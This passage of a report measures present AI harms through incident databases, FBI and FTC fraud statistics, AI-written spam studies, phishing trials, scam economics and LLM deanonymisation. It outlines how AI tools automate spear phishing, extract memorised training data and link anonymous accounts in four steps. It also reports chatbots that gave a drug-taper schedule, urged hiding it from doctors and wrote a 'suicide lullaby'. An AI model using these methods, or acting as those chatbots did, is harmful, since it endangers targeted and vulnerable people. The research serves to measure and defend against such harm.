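| Scams, impersonation and the tools behind them | 27 | 18% |
| Political and civic influence operations | 25 | 17% |
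| Errors in legal, policy and journalistic documents | 19 | 13% |
| Robots, robotaxis and other physical machines | 18 | 12% |
| Sexual abuse and intimate images | 12 | 8% |
| Privacy, identity, reputation and other fake media | 12 | 8% |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or delusion | 11 | 7% |
| Agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 | 7% |
| Public-sector power and automated decisions | 8 | 5% |
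| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 | 3% |

Scams are the largest group. Scams and privacy incidents together account for 39 records, or 26% of the batch, which is well short of a majority. Invented court citations and vehicle malfunctions together account for almost as many.

Atherton warns against reading the table that way. He writes that the groups are an editor's way of arranging the records and do not measure how often each harm occurred. Fake videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press, working backwards, for incidents that foreign media had missed. Of the 25 political records, 14 concern Kosovo, as does one of the scam records. Without those 15 records, the scam and privacy groups would make up 29% of the batch.

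A search of this kind can also inflate the number of scams. In an earlier batch, the AI Incident Database created separate records for four manipulated videos from 2023 and 2024 that showed public figures in Croatia, including the footballer Luka Modrić. The same batch has a record for a fake advert for a "miracle" cream in Albania and another for a hypertension product in Kosovo.

The date of a record is also a poor guide to when the harm happened. Only about a third of the first 122 records in Atherton's list describe events from May to July 2026, and one concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), for November 2025 to January 2026, covers 108 new records, but the rise from 108 to 148 may be due as much to the editors' searches as to any change in the number of incidents.

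### How the categories change the share

Few incidents in the privacy group involve privacy loss. The group includes a fake picture that misled authorities searching for an escaped wolf in Daejeon, South Korea, and a poster on Facebook that falsely announced an actor's death. Some of the clearest privacy cases are in other groups. The public-sector group includes facial recognition and licence-plate surveillance, and the group for agents includes an AI agent at Meta whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to employees not authorised to see it.

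A defender of the composition claim could therefore add the public-sector and intimate-image groups to the everyday trio, arguing that both involve a violation of privacy, and get 59 records, or 40%. A critic could count only the scams and get 18%.

A press analysis of the same database got a higher figure for fraud. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews went through the 346 incidents then on record for 2025 and found deepfakes, meaning fake audio, video or images of real people, in 179 of them. Fraud appeared in 132, and violent or unsafe content in 37. (Stanford HAI's total for the year is 16 higher, probably because the editors keep adding incidents to past years.)

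Deepfakes made up 52% of the incidents and fraud 38%, but the two overlap, because 107 of the 132 frauds used a deepfake. Adding the 179 deepfakes to the 132 frauds and subtracting the 107 counted twice gives 204 incidents, or 59% of the total. This does not show that everyday harms were the majority, because 72 of the deepfakes had nothing to do with fraud. Some of those may be fake campaign videos or sexual images of schoolgirls, which few people would call spam, fraud or privacy loss.

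Atherton gives each record one group, while Cybernews let an incident count under several headings. That alone would make fraud look larger in the Cybernews analysis. The categories also differ in kind, since a deepfake is a method and fraud is a purpose. One of Atherton's records describes a man in Egypt who used AI to fabricate sexual material and blackmail a relative. Atherton files the case under sexual abuse, but it could also be classified by method as a deepfake or by motive as extortion.

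Spam, fraud and privacy loss make up no more than half of the records under any choice of categories that keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words. But the records depend so heavily on what the editors search for and what the press tends to cover that a share of 26% or 38% is only weak evidence against the claim.

### Complaints to the FBI

Crime statistics come from people who say they were robbed or threatened, rather than from journalists, and give losses in dollars. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* records 1,008,597 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. AI featured in 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

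Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI losses, or 71%. A typical scheme starts with a text message or an advert and moves the victim to a chat group, where supposed insiders recommend a fake trading platform. The FBI says scammers use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and to make videos in which celebrities or chief executives appear to endorse the scheme. The average loss in an AI complaint is about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference comes from investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI and makes up only 41% of losses across all complaints.

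The FBI counts a complaint as "AI related" if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. It first tracked this in 2025, so there is no trend yet. The count must leave out victims who chatted with a language model for weeks and thought it was a person. It can also include fraud committed without AI. Some fraudsters sell imaginary AI trading systems, and a victim's complaint would mention AI even if the fraudsters had not used it.

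The FBI believes that the figure is too low, and it is probably right, because the email measurements discussed below also suggest this. Its own argument is weaker. AI investment losses were $632 million, compared with total investment losses of over $8 billion, and the FBI takes this gap to show that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The gap doesn't show this, because it would look the same if scammers had used AI in only a small share of cases.

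These statistics barely capture privacy loss. The closest category is personal data breach, with 67,456 complaints. Of these, 1,204 involved AI, with losses of $18.8 million, or 2% of the total for AI-related complaints. But people go to the FBI when they have lost money or know that somebody has stolen their data. A woman whose photograph ends up in a face-recognition database has lost no money and may never learn that it is there.

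The FBI's statistics also omit most harms other than spam, fraud and privacy loss. A jobseeker whom hiring software wrongly rejects, for example, does not complain to a cybercrime centre. Fraud dominates the dollar figures because the FBI counts crimes, and most crimes that cost people money online are frauds. Its share of those losses is therefore weak evidence of its share of all AI harm.

### From reported losses to estimated losses

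Most fraud victims report nothing, so several organisations have tried to estimate total losses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that it received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with reported losses of $15.9 billion. Allowing for underreporting, the FTC estimates that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, when they reported losing a little over $12 billion.

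The testimony cites a study in which only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Dividing the reported losses by 4.8% would multiply them by about 21, giving at least $250 billion. The FTC's estimate is about sixteen times the reported losses, so it must have made a smaller adjustment. None of these figures shows how much of the fraud involved AI.

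In the July update of *The Scam Economy* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates AI-related losses at $6.3 billion by multiplying the FBI's $893 million by 7.1. The multiplier comes from a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of financial fraud victims told the police or another law enforcement agency. The reasoning is that if one victim in seven reports, the true loss is about seven times the reported loss.

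The Federation's method works only if the victims who didn't report lost as much on average as those who did. Suppose 100 people fall for a scam. The 14 who report it lost $20,000 each, while the other 86 lost $1,000 each and decided a complaint wasn't worth the trouble. Reported losses are $280,000 and true losses are $366,000, or 1.3 times as much. The method would give about $2 million.

Another error makes the estimate too low. The survey asked about reports to law enforcement in general, and people who told only the local police would not appear in the FBI's figures. According to the Consumer Federation of America, some studies find reporting rates of 4% to 5%, which would make the multiplier 20 to 25 and the AI estimate about $18 billion to $22 billion. Because the two errors have opposite effects, it is uncertain whether the findings are "a floor rather than a ceiling", as the Federation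 called them in the March edition.

The multiplier is also not specific to AI. The survey took place five years before ChatGPT's release, and the Federation multiplied AI losses and total losses by the same number, so AI's share remains 4.3% after the adjustment. The method would not detect chatbot use that victims failed to notice, even if it affected half of all fraud victims.

| Figure | What it covers | Reported | Estimated |
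|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | All internet crime complaints, 2025 | $20.9 billion | None |
| FBI | The part that mentions AI | $893 million | None |
| FTC | Consumer fraud reports, 2025 | $15.9 billion | None |
| FTC | Consumer fraud reports, 2024 | Over $12 billion | Up to $195.9 billion |
| Consumer Federation of America | The FBI's 2025 total, multiplied by 7.1 | $20.9 billion | $148.2 billion |
| Consumer Federation of America | The FBI's AI part, multiplied by 7.1 | $893 million | $6.3 billion |

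Adding the FBI's $20.9 billion to the FTC's $15.9 billion counts some thefts twice, because the FBI's complaint centre is one of the nearly 180 sources whose reports go into the FTC's database.

The Consumer Federation of America made a similar mistake in its press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The Federation wrote that Americans lost $148.2 billion in 2025 and that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", which would bring the total to $154.5 billion. But the $148.2 billion already includes the $6.3 billion, because the AI complaints are among the million complaints to the FBI.

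Estimates of AI-enabled fraud in the United States thus range from under $1 billion to perhaps $22 billion a year. The middle estimate is several times California's $1 billion threshold, though no single incident comes near that threshold. Fraud on this scale is a serious harm. Whether it is most of the harm AI does depends on how much harm a wrongful arrest or a rejected job application causes, and these sources don't give a dollar value for either.

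### Why spam is missing, and how to measure it

None of Atherton's ten groups covers spam. An incident has a date and a victim, and one junk email is too trivial to report. A billion junk emails may waste more time than any event in the database, but they still don't count as an incident. Incident collections occasionally include a news story about spam as a whole. The OECD's collection has *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), but as a single entry that counts the same as one deepfake.

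A better approach is to sample the traffic. The study behind that entry, *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), did this with hundreds of thousands of emails. The researchers, mainly from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, worked with Barracuda, a company that sells email security and had detected the emails as malicious. According to *Over half of spam emails now generated by AI, new study finds* (Hipolito, 2025), the study found that AI had written more than half of the spam and 14% of the emails in business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to send money.

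It is hard to tell whether a person or an AI wrote an email, because senders don't disclose it. The emails date from February 2022 to April 2025, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If a detector flags an email from spring 2022 as AI-written, it is almost certainly a false alarm. The rate of false alarms in those early months shows how far to trust the detector on later emails.

Spammers seem to use AI for fairly limited purposes. TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* reports Hao as saying that they mainly use it to get past spam filters and to remove typos and grammatical errors. The messages are not noticeably more urgent or manipulative. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that AI-written emails are more formal, and that attackers seem to test which wordings get through and win clicks, much as advertisers do.

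The OECD's headline overstates these results. The sample comes from one company's customers, mostly in countries where English is widely spoken, so it cannot represent "global" spam. It also includes only emails that Barracuda caught, so if AI helps messages get past filters, those messages are missing from the data. The "majority" claim is true of spam but not of business email compromise, where people still wrote 86% of the emails.

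The share of spam written by AI also doesn't measure how much spam is sent. If spammers sent as many emails in 2025 as in 2022 but had a chatbot write half of them, recipients would hardly be worse off. To show that AI increased spam, one would need to know how much the total grew and how much it would have grown without AI.

The study is most useful as a check on the FBI's figures. Complainants mentioned AI in 135 of 24,768 cases of business email compromise, or 0.5%. The share in Barracuda's emails was 14%, about 25 times as high. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Barracuda's covers attempts and the FBI's covers complaints. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime also includes only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI complaints. But these differences seem too small to explain the gap. Complainants probably mention AI so rarely because an employee who receives a fluent email from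 the "finance director" has no way to know that a machine wrote it.

Even after correcting for this, the fact that AI wrote 14% of the emails wouldn't show that it caused 14% of the losses, because some of those frauds would have worked just as well with a message the criminal had typed. Policy depends on the marginal effect, which is the harm AI adds beyond what people would have done with older tools, and we can't measure that by counting AI-written emails.

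Scammers also use channels other than email. The FTC's testimony lists text messages as their most common way to make contact and social media as the one that leads to the largest losses, over $2 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The Consumer Federation cites an AP-NORC poll in which 58% of American adults said they receive a suspected scam attempt every day. According to a record in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blocked 1.6 million attempts an hour by bots to create accounts between April 2024 and April 2025, which works out to about 14 billion over the year. Neither the poll nor Microsoft's figure separates activity that used AI from activity that used older software.

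In the FBI's figures, the volume of messages has little to do with the money lost. Phishing and spoofing, the FBI's category for bulk impersonation by email, text or phone, drew 191,561 complaints, more than any other crime, but losses were $216 million, about 1% of the total and $1,100 per complaint. Business email compromise drew an eighth as many complaints but caused fourteen times the losses, about $123,000 per complaint. So far, AI has spread furthest in the kind of email that costs recipients the least money.

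### Severity, visibility and events that have not happened

The database counts each record once, however many people it concerns. In the spring of 2026 Atherton added two records for two families in Florida with missing dogs. Scammers had used AI-generated pictures to pretend they had found the dogs, so that they could collect money for a fake vet's bill. A single record covers a romance scam in Taiwan in which, prosecutors allege, a ring using voice-changing software took at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people. Another covers both the billions of sign-ups Microsoft blocked and $4 billion in fraud attempts. If the database counted victims or dollars, fraud's share would be much higher than 18%.

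Weighting the records by deaths would have the opposite effect. A system that skipped graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona has one record, and so does an AI targeting system that reportedly played a part in a deadly American strike on a primary school in Iran. The deaths in Atherton's 148 records fall mostly in the groups for chatbots, physical machines and public bodies, so someone who cares most about lives lost could conclude that spam, fraud and privacy loss hardly matter.

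The records also over-represent visible harms. A fake video of a prime minister selling cryptocurrency is public, and journalists like to write about it. In the Eightfold case (last group of the table), software allegedly scored job applicants in secret for employers, and an applicant who never hears of the score has nothing to report. Many such harms reach the database only when somebody sues or leaks a document, often years later. Stanford HAI adds that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. Harm to poor people in countries with few reporters probably goes unrecorded most often.

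Better reporting could reduce all these biases, but it would not help estimate the risk of a catastrophe. An event that has never happened has a count of zero, whatever its probability. ChatGPT has been public for almost four years. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 5% a year, the chance of four years without one would have been 81% (0.95⁴). At 10% a year, it would have been 66%. Four years without a catastrophe rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only a yearly risk above about 53%.

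Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade works out at a little more than 1% a year if the risk is steady. Someone who accepted that estimate would have put the chance of a clean record so far at about 96%, so the clean record is very weak evidence against the estimate and no evidence for it. If the danger grows with each generation of models, we can infer even less about the years ahead from the years of weak models.

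Safety engineers in other fields partly get round this problem by studying near misses. The AI Incident Database is modelled partly on aviation's records and accepts near harms as well as harms. Its group for agents and cybersecurity is the most likely to contain forerunners of something worse, but it has only 11 records. Atherton notes that several noteworthy events involving agents, from the end of July, came too late for his table. Aviation investigators can also use a long history of crashes to test whether a given kind of near miss precedes disaster. AI has had no catastrophe to compare its near misses with, so nobody can yet work out from the incident records how likely a catastrophe is.

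## Experiments on what AI adds to fraud and privacy loss

To measure AI's marginal effect, researchers need a comparison, such as the same fraud with an email written by a person, or the same search for somebody's identity with older software. Counts of incidents and complaints don't provide one. Several groups have made such comparisons since 2023. An economic model from a decade earlier helps explain their results by separating the costs that AI can reduce from those that were already close to zero.

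### The cost of a conversation

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2012) asked why fraudsters who promise a share of an African fortune stick to a story that most people find comical. Herley argued that an email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply takes up the fraudster's time, and most people who reply to a believable story will never pay. A ridiculous story puts off sceptical people at the start, so the fraudster spends his time on the few who might pay.

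In a slightly simplified form, the model is:

profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

N is the number of people contacted, d is the share of them who can be defrauded, t is the share of those people the fraudster succeeds in defrauding, and G is his gain from each. In the second half of the formula, which covers the people who can't be defrauded, f is the share who reply and waste his time, and C is the cost of each such conversation.

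In an invented example, a fraudster emails a million people, of whom 100 can be defrauded. He defrauds half of them, taking $2,000 from each, for a total of $100,000. If 1% of the others reply, he also has nearly 10,000 conversations that earn him nothing. The scam breaks even if each of these conversations costs him about $10. At $20 each, the conversations cost about $200,000 and the scam loses about $100,000. At $0.50 each, they cost about $5,000 and the scam earns about $95,000.

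Cheaper emails would make far less difference. If each email cost a tenth of a cent, making them free would save the fraudster $1,000, whereas the cheaper conversations save him $195,000.

Cheaper conversations also change whom the fraudster approaches. Suppose he ranks people by how likely they look to pay, and works down the list until the next group would cost as much as it brings in. In Herley's notation, he should stop where the slope dt/df, the rate at which t rises as f rises, equals (1 − d)/d × C/G. With the figures above, that is about 100 at $20 a conversation and 2.5 at $0.50. In Herley's example, the ranking puts a potential victim above a hopeless prospect 90% of the time. With that ranking, he should pursue only about 5% of the people he could defraud when the slope is 100, and about 66% when it is 2.5. Out of a million people, he would then have 66 victims instead of 5.

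In Freethink's *4 dangers of artificial intelligence*, written when GPT-4 was new, the essayist Rohit Krishnan argued that spam brings a low return unless model calls become much cheaper, and that even then it needs some way to get money or secrets out of people. His argument holds for spam, which Herley treats as the case in which C is roughly zero, so AI can hardly make it cheaper. It applies less to fraud, because a fraudster already has a way to get the money, and conversation is one of his main expenses.

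Interviews with people who have seen the scams from inside give a better reason for doubt. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of trafficking. The gangs practise romance-baiting, in which they chat affectionately with a victim for weeks before inviting them to invest on a fake cryptocurrency platform. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust by text, work that seems well suited to a language model. But insiders said that cost was the main barrier to fully automating it, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to models.

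Even so, all 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI, from late 2024 onwards, reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. This lets workers write fluently in Spanish or Arabic, so a gang can reach more victims. None of the insiders described a scam that ran from start to finish without people, and senior staff always handled the last stage, when the victim hands over the money. The comparison with forced labour may change as models get cheaper or the police raid more compounds.

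### Emails sent to real people

Many researchers have sent AI-written phishing emails to people and counted how many clicked on the link. The table below compares four of these trials. The earliest, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), compared emails by GPT with emails that people designed using a set of rules about persuasion. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched the web for each target and wrote a tailored email without human help. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written emails to older volunteers from two groups in California. The largest of the four, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues,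 2026), tested the staff of a German university. Three other trials were larger, with roughly 9,000 to 37,000 people, but according to Czybik and colleagues they did not tailor the emails to individual readers.

| Trial | People | Clicked on generic email | Clicked on AI email | Clicked on human expert's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
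| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | Not tested | 11% | Not tested |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | About 4% | 10% | 24% |

The 2024 result attracted the most attention, and Heiding, Lermen and colleagues have since published the same click rates in a journal, in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026). The participants were mostly students and others around universities. They had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and did not know that anyone would track their clicks. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. The fourth group, whose AI emails a person could correct before sending, clicked 56% of the time, so human help made little difference.

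The click rate was 54% for AI-written emails and 12% for generic ones, but the difference can't all be credited to AI, because the AI-written emails were also more closely tailored to the reader. Human experts also reached 54%, with a single message about a research collaboration sent to their whole group. The trial therefore suggests that AI added nothing to the click rate a skilled person could get. With 25 people in a group, though, the true rates could differ by more than 20 points in either direction, so the trial can't show that they are equal. AI's advantage was in saving labour, since the tool gathered accurate and useful information on 88% of the participants by itself. The researchers also calculate, from an economic model and not from the trial, that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences.

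Czybik and colleagues had enough people to measure smaller differences. They started with only email addresses and ran modest open models on their own hardware. They report that AI tailoring almost tripled the click rate, from 3.7% or 4.1% for the two generic emails to 10%. But most of those generic emails went to staff about whom the web search had found nothing, and these people may have been less likely to click on anything, for instance because they had left or rarely used their accounts. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 staff who did have a public profile. Their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across six subgroups and averaged about 6%. Compared with this group, AI tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7, which is still a real effect but a good deal smaller than the one reported.

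Human tailoring worked much better, with 24% of recipients clicking. A senior researcher spent five minutes reading about each of 100 people and two minutes writing to each, or 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The AI emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. If the researcher's time were worth $20 an hour, a click on a human-written email would cost almost $10, more than thirty times as much. A criminal with an unlimited list of addresses may do better still with generic emails, which cost almost nothing. AI tailoring is worth the money when the list is limited, as when a gang wants to get into one particular company.

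To the researchers' surprise, staff with the most public information about them clicked least on the tailored emails, at 6.3%, against 12.7% for those with the least. When the model had a lot of material, it paraphrased and wandered off the subject, so its emails contained fewer concrete facts about the reader. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated emails that a model had written with four increasing levels of detail about their jobs. With each extra level, the odds that a worker would say they'd click rose by 28%. But workers also said that a wrong or vague detail, or a request that came through the wrong channel, made them suspicious. So more data helps a fraudster only if the model uses it correctly.

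These workers knew that every email was fake phishing, so their answers show how convincing the emails looked but can't predict how they would respond to one at work. The same limit applies to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), in which people rated AI emails based on public social media as slightly more realistic than a comparison set of phishing emails (4.17 against 3.77). The more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it.

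The trial with older adults is harder to interpret. Twelve of the 108 volunteers clicked on at least one email, and Heiding and Lermen describe them as "compromised", although they only clicked. The trial shows that AI can write emails that fool some older people, but without a control group it doesn't show that these emails work better than ordinary ones. The students in 2024 clicked on adapted spam at about the same rate. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received up to three emails within days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

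### Long chats and cloned voices

Most frauds start with a click, but the costly ones depend on trust that takes longer to build. Gressel and colleagues tested this trust-building stage with 22 volunteers from around a university, who each chatted by text with two partners for seven days. The volunteers thought both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the humans persuaded four (18%). Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, which one called "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

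This is the only result here in which AI clearly beat people, and it rests on a difference of six app installations. The partners recommended different apps, one a puzzle game and the other a productivity tool, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the tool. The human partners were university staff who had six hours' training and chatted as part of their jobs. Workers in scam compounds have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas, so the researchers expect real scammers to do better than the staff did. Even so, AI is tireless and attentive, which is an obvious advantage in a fraud that lasts for weeks.

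Voice fraud is a different problem because the fraudster usually pretends to be somebody the victim knows. In a study published in 2023, Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, who detected 73% of the fakes. Cloning has improved since then. In 2025 Sarah Barrington and colleagues at Berkeley reported that listeners took a cloned voice and the original for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

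A listener in such a test hears strangers, has time to think and knows that some clips are fake. A grandmother who gets a call from her "grandson" in jail knows the real voice well, which should help her, but she is frightened and isn't expecting a fake. Nobody can tell from the detection rates whether knowing the voice helps her more than fear and lack of suspicion hurt her. Callers were also posing as grandchildren in trouble before voice cloning existed, using a bad line and crying to disguise their voices. To measure what cloning adds, a researcher would have to play the clone to some grandparents and an actor's voice to others, then see who sent money, and an ethics board would be right to refuse such an experiment.

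### Three ways a model can expose someone

Stories about AI and privacy often confuse three processes with different victims and different remedies.

First, a language model can expose personal data by repeating its training text. It can store some passages word for word, especially those that occur many times in the training data. An attacker gets the model to produce a lot of text and checks which parts are copies. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 such passages, some with people's contact details. The attack can only expose people whose data was in the training set, and the attacker has little control over whose details come out. Much of the text was already on the public web, so the added harm is greatest when the source was private or its owner had since taken it down.

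A model can read hundreds of a person's comments and guess their city, age, income or job, even if that person isn't in its training data. Someone who complains about a tram line, mentions a local holiday and remembers a television programme from primary school has given clues to their city and age. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this in 2023 on the comments of 520 Reddit users, and the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The attacker needs only the comments and a chatbot. Deleting names doesn't prevent this, because the clues are in the ordinary content. The 15% of guesses that were wrong could also hurt people if an insurer or a landlord acted on them.

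Linking goes further and attaches a name to the account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as four steps. First, a model extracts identifying facts from a person's posts, such as jobs, interests and writing habits. Software then searches a large set of profiles for the most similar ones. Next, a stronger model compares the leading candidates and picks one or none. Finally, it gives a confidence score so that the attacker can ignore doubtful matches.

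The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had an account on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. They stripped names and links from the forum accounts and tried to match each profile to its owner's account among about 89,000 users. At 99% precision, meaning that 99% of the guesses were right, the full method correctly identified 45% of the people, a measure called recall. Without the reasoning step, recall fell to 4.4%. An older matching technique, which computer scientists had once used to identify people from their Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

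In a separate test, an AI agent searching the open web by itself named 226 of 338 Hacker News users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. The searches cost $1 to $4 per user, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had published after removing some personal details, although the researchers could only check those matches by hand.

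The attack works much better on people who write more, and a throwaway account with two comments is still fairly safe. The researchers split each Reddit user's film comments into two artificial accounts and allowed one in ten of the attack's guesses to be wrong. It linked 3% of users who had mentioned a single film in both accounts, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues say their test profiles were probably easier to match than real ones. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than an official account resembles a secret one. The researchers therefore expect recall to fall in real use but argue that wrong guesses should stay rare.

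Even rare errors can outnumber correct matches when few of the people searched have a secret account. In the matching test, every LinkedIn profile had a matching account to find. Suppose an employer runs the same attack on 1,000 staff, of whom only 10 have a secret account. At the tested rates, it would find four or five of them. If it guessed wrongly as often as in the test, about five times per 1,000 searches, it would also accuse about five people of writing things they didn't write. Precision, the share of matches that are correct, would fall from 99% to about 50%.

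AI is far better at deanonymisation than older software, but it may be no better than a skilled investigator, because the models use the same clues that a person would notice, as Staab and colleagues had observed for inference. The investigator needs hours, however, and nobody pays for hours of work on an ordinary forum user. In both phishing and deanonymisation, AI mostly reduces the work needed to target each person, so people who were safe because they weren't worth the trouble lose that protection.

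### From clicks and matches to losses

None of these experiments measured lost money. After a click, the victim still has to type in a password or make a payment, and the criminal has to get the money out. One of the older adults who clicked, a retired physician of 85, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. If banks stop most such payments, a large rise in clicks may produce only a small rise in losses.

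The later stages can also limit a gang's income. Herley noted that criminals may steal passwords by the million but need money mules (people who pass stolen funds through their own accounts) to empty the bank accounts. If a gang has 500 passwords and its mules can handle only 50 accounts a month, getting 1,000 more passwords through AI would not increase its victims' losses. AI that recruited mules would help the gang more, but none of the four phishing trials tested AI for recruiting them.

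Other features of the trials make the danger look smaller than it is. Czybik and colleagues had to warn staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and they used small models to keep personal data on their own machines. The 2024 trial and the week of chats used models that developers have since surpassed several times. On the other hand, the German researchers had the university's spam filter let their emails through, which an ordinary criminal can't arrange. When they ran the emails past the filter separately, it flagged only 1 of 3,949, so the exemption probably made little difference.

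A deanonymisation benchmark is even further from measuring harm, because a stalker, an employer or a government must still want the name and act on it. Someone who then loses a job over an old post may never learn how the employer found it. For ethical reasons, Lermen and colleagues avoided testing the attack on real pseudonymous accounts on Hacker News and Reddit. Their work shows that the attack is cheap and often accurate, but not that it is widely used.

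### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to detect phishing. In the 2024 study, Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether each email in a set was suspicious. It caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, but the set contained only 18 legitimate emails. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail, too much for an office to tolerate, would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. A useful test would need thousands of ordinary emails, including hard cases such as a real colleague urgently asking for a payment.

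Long frauds are harder to detect because each message looks harmless on its own. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting chats through three popular content filters, which caught none of them. These filters are designed to detect threats, abuse or obvious crime, and a scammer's message asking how someone's day went contains none of these.

In Herley's model, wasting the fraudster's time is another defence. Defenders could have chatbots answer scam emails and play gullible victims, which raises f. When a conversation costs the fraudster $20, ten thousand decoys cost him $200,000. If he automates his side too, a conversation costs $0.50 and the same decoys cost him only $5,000. Wiping out the $95,000 profit in the earlier example would then take about 190,000 decoys. Decoys therefore work best against gangs that still rely on people.

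Some protections don't depend on recognising AI. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that co-led the university trial, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will compromise some accounts and to contain the damage. A second login step makes a stolen password less useful, and restricted access stops an intruder from moving through the whole network. A family can deal with a cloned voice by hanging up and calling the grandson's own number. These measures work equally well against human fraudsters, so an organisation can justify them without knowing how much of the threat comes from AI.

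Privacy loss has fewer remedies of this kind. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but once a stalker has learned someone's name, that can't be undone. Software can remove identifying details before a company publishes a data set, but Lermen and colleagues cite evidence that even sophisticated removal leaves enough information to identify people. A forum user can write less from now on, but attackers may already have copies of ten years of comments, and they will be able to analyze them with better models.

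## Case reports and studies of other present harms

Researchers can send fake phishing emails to volunteers, but it would be unethical to run experiments that expose suicidal teenagers to a chatbot or let software errors lead the police to arrest innocent people. The evidence on such harms comes mostly from individual cases that lawyers, journalists and doctors have described. A well-documented case proves that a harm happens and shows how it came about, but it can't show how common the harm is, and it often leaves open whether it would have happened without AI.

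### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

The death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old former Amazon engineer in Seattle, is one of the best-documented cases. She had severe epilepsy and worried that her anti-seizure drug was affecting her speech when she needed to do well in job interviews. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, she asked ChatGPT in January 2026 about reducing the dose. Her parents allege that it gave her a day-by-day schedule for stopping within about 25 days and at times encouraged her to hide the taper from her doctors. She died in February, about two days after her last dose. The medical examiner attributed the death to her epilepsy. The New York Times reviewed her chat history and found that she had expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times.

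The death and its medical cause are established, and the chat history records the advice. No court has decided whether that advice killed her. Her neurologist said he would not have considered taking her off the drug, so she is very unlikely to have got such a schedule from him. That makes it more likely that ChatGPT's advice led to her death, although she might have stopped taking the pills without it. OpenAI replied that the model was an older version that is no longer available.

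The case of James Gates is much less certain. He is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, prosecutors dropped an attempted murder charge against her in April 2026 for lack of evidence.

Many of the suits concern suicide, where it is easier to establish what the chatbot wrote than what effect it had. Austin Gordon, aged 40, died in November 2025. His mother's complaint says ChatGPT turned his favourite children's book into a "suicide lullaby", according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. If the logs are genuine, they prove that the model wrote it, but not that he would otherwise have lived. When the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his "misuse" of the product. In *Helping people when they need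 it most*, however, OpenAI admitted more generally that some content it should have blocked got through, usually because its screening software rated the content as less serious than it was.

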